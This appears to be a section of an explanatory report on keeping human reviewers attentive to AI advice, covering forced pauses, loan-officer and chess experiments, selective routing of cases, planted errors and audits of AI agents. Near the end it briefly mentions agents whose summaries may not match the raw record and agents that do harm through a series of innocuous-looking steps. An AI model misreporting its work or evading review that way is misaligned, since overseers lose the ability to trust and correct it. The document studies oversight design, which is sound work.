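Some decisions don't need a separate judgement for each case. If an insurer rejects a claim because the patient submitted it twice, a doctor has nothing to add. In such cases, it is more useful to review the rule. Suppose a rule wrongly denies 5% of the claims it catches. A doctor who spends one day examining 24 of them at random, at 20 minutes each, has a 71% chance of finding at least one mistake, and correcting the rule could then help thousands of patients. This works because the insurer can reopen the old claims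 and pay them, whereas a mistaken air strike can't be remedied afterwards.

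## What makes people slow down where it helps, and at what cost?

A compulsory wait doesn't make anyone read a file. Researchers have looked for better ways to make people think, such as having them decide before they see the machine's advice. This reduces how much wrong advice they follow, but it takes time on every case and may also lead them to reject more right advice. Remedies that slow people down only on selected cases look more efficient, although few of the tests took place at work:

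| Remedy | What the person has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forced pause | Decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it | Short online sessions |
| Adaptive assistance | Work with as much help as the software chooses to give | Short online sessions |
| Advice with reasons after a first decision | Judge a loan alone, then reconsider | Field experiments at lenders |
| Attention signal | Find the answer herself when the software says a decision matters | Full games of chess |
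| Selective assignment | Decide only the cases the machine leaves to her | Online fact-checking |
| Planted errors, audits and stated reasons | Catch deliberate mistakes, face later checks, justify approvals | A proposal without a trial |

### Forced pauses

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rarely weigh each recommendation separately. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. The remedy comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

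The experiment had 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong for three of every 12 meals. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three kinds of pause had similar effects, so the table combines them:

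| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (implied) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

People followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions after a forced pause, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. About a quarter of the time, they rejected the AI's wrong ingredient but chose another wrong one.

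The pauses hardly changed accuracy over all meals. The last row, which follows from the first two because the AI was right about nine meals in 12, suggests that the pauses also made people slightly worse at using right suggestions, though this 5-point loss could easily be due to chance. If the loss is real, the pauses raise overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases, because people gain 19 points where it is wrong and lose 5 where it is right. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. A pause could still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

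The time added depends on the kind of pause. Participants took an average of 15 minutes for 26 meals and two questionnaires, or less than 35 seconds per meal, so a 30-second wait is very long for this task. Having people decide before seeing the system's advice can add less time. In the later alien puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, this reduced overreliance while adding 3 to 14 seconds per case.

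People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them from the AI's errors. Those who liked or trusted a system more did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets staff choose the interface they like most may therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forced pauses helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure of success. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers that identified both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Both groups improved about equally at identifying the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively.

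### Fitting the help to the person and the case

A forced pause wastes time when the AI is right, so it would help to pause people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and software can pick out a tenth of all cases where the AI's error rate is 32%. If people respond as they did in the meal experiment, pausing them on only those cases would raise accuracy on those cases by 2.7 points, or about 0.3 points overall. Pausing them on every case would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points and require ten times as many pauses.

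Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos have since tried to train software to choose what kind of help to give and when. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method. First, 142 people chose exercise plans for imaginary patients while the software picked the type of help at random. The software then learned from these records which type had led to the best results in each situation.

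The researchers could set the software to aim for accurate decisions, learning, or both. Accuracy improved consistently, but learning improved only in part, probably because the software had much less information about what helps people learn. Every decision showed whether the help had led to a right answer, but learning was measured only by the test questions at the end.

Harvard's engineering school describes two larger experiments, with 316 and 964 online participants. The software adjusted its help based on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking and the AI's confidence. It could show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. People using software designed to maximize accuracy made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than either the AI or people working alone.

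It is less clear how much of this gain came from fitting the help to the person. A simple rule, such as withholding the answer whenever the AI is unsure, might do almost as well and would be easier to explain to staff. The higher accuracy also does not show whether people followed fewer wrong recommendations, more right ones, or both. To fit the help to each person, a workplace would have to collect data on its employees' skill and personality and update it as they learn.

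### Loan officers who decide before they see the algorithm

The best field evidence comes from lending. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with Tian Lu of Arizona State University, presents his experiment as evidence that encouraging loan officers to question an algorithm makes their decisions more accurate and fairer, but the experiment did not vary encouragement.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, by Wang, Zhang and Lu, officers decided on each application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether officers had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than both the officers' first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations. Because all the officers decided first, the experiment didn't test whether deciding first helped.

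Seeing the algorithm's reasons made the collaboration more valuable when officers had rich information from other sources and less valuable when they had little. Officers with little other information may have accepted the reasons because they had nothing to check them against.

Lu says the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Officers were most likely to correct a real mistake when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict the reasons listed for it, such as a recommended rejection based mainly on a steady job and punctual repayments. Seeing the reasons made officers' disagreements more accurate, but not much more frequent.

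Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse, as one would expect from the arithmetic. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. An officer who overrides it 40 times and is right in 30 of them gets 920 applications right. One who overrides it 200 times and is right in 50 corrects more of the algorithm's mistakes but gets only 800 applications right.

Lu uses "fairer" to mean that officers rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This doesn't show that men and women, for example, received equal treatment. Lu and Zhang (2025) offer some evidence on this in *1 + 1 > 2?*, from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. When officers had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, gender gaps shrank and fewer borrowers defaulted than under the machine's decisions alone. With only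 one of the two, officers added nothing to the machine's performance.

Neither Lu's interview nor the abstract of *The Power of Disagreement* reports how large the gains were or how long the decisions took. As with second-reader use in radiology, deciding first is unlikely to save the officers time.

Two later field experiments come closer to testing encouragement. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, lists both as under review. In one, evaluators at a microlender deliberated more and decided more accurately when prompts led them to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances. In the other, a message presented the evaluators as the main authority. They examined information more deeply and became more selective about the AI's advice, apparently without deciding worse or finding the work harder. If these results hold up, a prompt may have fewer drawbacks than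 a forced pause.

The same page describes a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology company, in which either buyers or only their managers saw the AI's recommendations. Buyers who saw the recommendations put in less effort, and costs rose. Buyers worked harder when only their managers saw the recommendations, partly because they felt monitored. But a manager who has the AI's answer may ignore what the buyer knows. The research team is still writing up this experiment.

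### Telling people that a move matters

A machine can also show people which decisions need thought without telling them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess, where software can identify the best move very reliably. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games, some without help and some with signals at critical moments. Action signals showed the best move, while attention signals indicated only that the decision was important.

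| | Action signal | Attention signal |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the signalled move | Short | Longer, more careful thought |
| Quality of that move | Improved most | Improved less |
| Later moves without a signal | Slower, with more mistakes | Stronger |
| Overall, compared with no AI | Better | Better |

The time saved on one move therefore overstates the time saved over a whole game. Something similar could happen if a caseworker accepts a recommendation in ten seconds but then needs longer for the next decision about the same family.

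Poulidis and colleagues attribute the weaker play to lost concentration. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, one player told them, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Another possible cause is that the best move can lead to a position the player doesn't know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program chooses its best move on the assumption that equally good moves will follow. A move's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the position it leads to, which depends on who plays from there. Suppose one move wins 90% of games if a computer plays the rest, but 50% if the player does. A simpler move wins 80% for the computer and 60% for the player. The program recommends the first move, although the second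 is better for the player.

Both explanations predict slower and worse play after an action signal, but they call for different remedies. A player who has stopped concentrating needs a reason to think, while one in an unfamiliar position needs simpler advice. Comparing players who reached the same position with and without a signal would help to tell the explanations apart.

Experts gained more than 70% as much from attention signals as from action signals. Weaker players gained less, probably because they couldn't find the right move even when they knew there was one. Attention signals also need time to work, so Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals for emergencies, such as warning a pilot of an imminent collision.

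The chess signals were highly accurate, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people handle wrong recommendations. An attention signal can't mislead anyone about the right answer, but it can fail to appear, and a worker who relies on signals may then relax, as the students in Skitka's simulated flights did. The German mammography programme reduces this risk by showing its safety-net alert only after the radiologist has judged the examination normal.

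### Sending each case to a person or a machine

All these remedies keep a person involved in every decision. Selective assignment instead lets the machine decide some cases alone and sends the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment.

If an AI's probabilities are reliable, they give its accuracy on each statement. Its answer of "true" will be right 95% of the time for statements it rates 95% likely to be true, but only 55% of the time for those it rates 55% likely. The researchers measured how often people were right when they saw each probability, then gave each type of statement to either people or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

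The AI did better on the statements it was confident about, because people gave its probability too little weight. People did better on the statements it was uncertain about, but an uncertain probability contains little information they can use, so advice adds almost nothing there. Few cases benefit from using both the AI and a person, because advice is most informative where the AI would do better alone.

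A second round of the experiment tested five policies. The best one let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and showed people its probability for the rest. Hiding the probability made no clear difference. When people had to make every decision, showing them the probability as one of three levels helped about as much as showing the exact figure. Predictions based on the first round were within 1.6 percentage points of each policy's actual accuracy.

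The AI in the chest X-ray experiment was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so it could probably take many of those cases too. But work can also be divided on grounds other than the AI's confidence. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed more when they collected soft information, so an application involving complicated family circumstances might go to an officer even when the AI's confidence is high.

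An organisation also has to count the cost of people's time. It should send a case to a person if:

her chance of being right − the machine's chance > cost of her time / loss from a mistake

Suppose a mistake on an insurance claim costs $100 and a full review costs $5. A review is then worth its cost only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 5 points. The machine is 97% accurate on 80 of every 100 claims and 65% accurate on the other 20. A reviewer gets 80% of those 20 right. Sending her only those 20 raises the number of right decisions from 90.6 to 93.6 per 100 and costs $100 in time. A slower process that took $5 worth of time on every claim would cost $400 more than this, so it would have to get about 98 of every 100 claims right to be worth the extra cost.

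The advantage disappears if the machine can't identify the claims it is likely to get wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would have a 90.6% chance of being right on every claim, and the insurer couldn't tell which 20 needed a person. Slowing everyone down may then be the only way to catch mistakes, if people can recognise them.

Selective assignment also has drawbacks that wouldn't show up in a short experiment. People who see only difficult cases lose practice on ordinary ones, and nobody notices if the machine begins to make high-confidence mistakes. To catch these, the insurer would need to review a random sample of the claims it automates. The law also rules out full automation in some cases. An insurer that must have a doctor review its medical denials could automate approvals and send every proposed denial to the doctor.

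The share of cases worth sending to people may shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the AI in their experiment, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever AI gave it.

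### Planted errors and audits

Organisations that keep people in charge of every case need to know whether those people are still checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", in an AI agent's work. If the person overseeing the agent misses them, her employer could give her a break, move her to another task or retrain her.

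Planting errors lets an employer measure how many a reviewer catches, which acceptance rates can't show, because the employer knows which recommendations are wrong. It also avoids verifying hundreds of cases to find a few natural errors. Suppose an employer plants ten errors. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors has only a 3% chance of catching five or fewer, while one who has slipped to 50% has a 62% chance. An employer who steps in when a reviewer catches five or fewer will rarely bother a careful reviewer, but will miss more than a third of those who have slipped to 50%.

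Planting errors may also change how carefully people check. The insurance reviewer who lost $50 for each uncaught error stopped checking when the software was wrong in 7% of cases, because a check took $2 worth of her time and saved her only $1.75 on average. Suppose two more of every 100 claims now contain a planted error, and missing one also costs her $50. A check now saves her $2.25 on average, so she starts checking again and catches half of the real errors, but she spends $2 worth of her time on every claim.

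This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, she may learn to look only for those. If they are too common, she may start to reject sound recommendations, so the employer should count those rejections too. Someone must also remove any planted errors she misses before a patient receives a false denial.

In an audit, a second person looks for real errors in work already done. They can re-examine past decisions or compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw record. An audit doesn't slow the original decision, but someone has to do the work later, and the damage may already have happened.

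Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking ordinary records for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. People who have learned that a system is reliable can show similar patterns, as in the clot-detection records, so these signs are better used to decide where to plant errors than to judge anybody. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure may become less useful once people have a reason to improve their score.

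### Giving reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues' more direct proposal is to make people think before they approve an agent's work. At important moments, the software would display questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" People might also have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one.

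People usually have to explain only their overrides, which gives them an incentive to agree just to avoid writing. Asking for reasons before every approval would remove that incentive, but it would take far longer, because people approve most requests. The software could instead ask only about the few requests that could do the most damage.

The paper therefore combines questions with ways to reduce the number of approvals. An agent could act without permission within clear limits, and it could present finished work for review instead of asking at every step. Automatic checks could handle anything that doesn't need judgement. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and an agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

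*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't test any of these measures. Its evidence that overseeing AI wears down the overseer comes partly from people's own accounts and early studies. It discusses the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise.

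Stating reasons could also become a habit that requires no thought. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to depart from a recommendation, and a programmer could come to type "tests pass" before every approval. A company could test this by asking half of its programmers for reasons and planting the same errors in the work both groups review. It would need to compare how many errors each group caught, how much sound work they rejected and how long they took.
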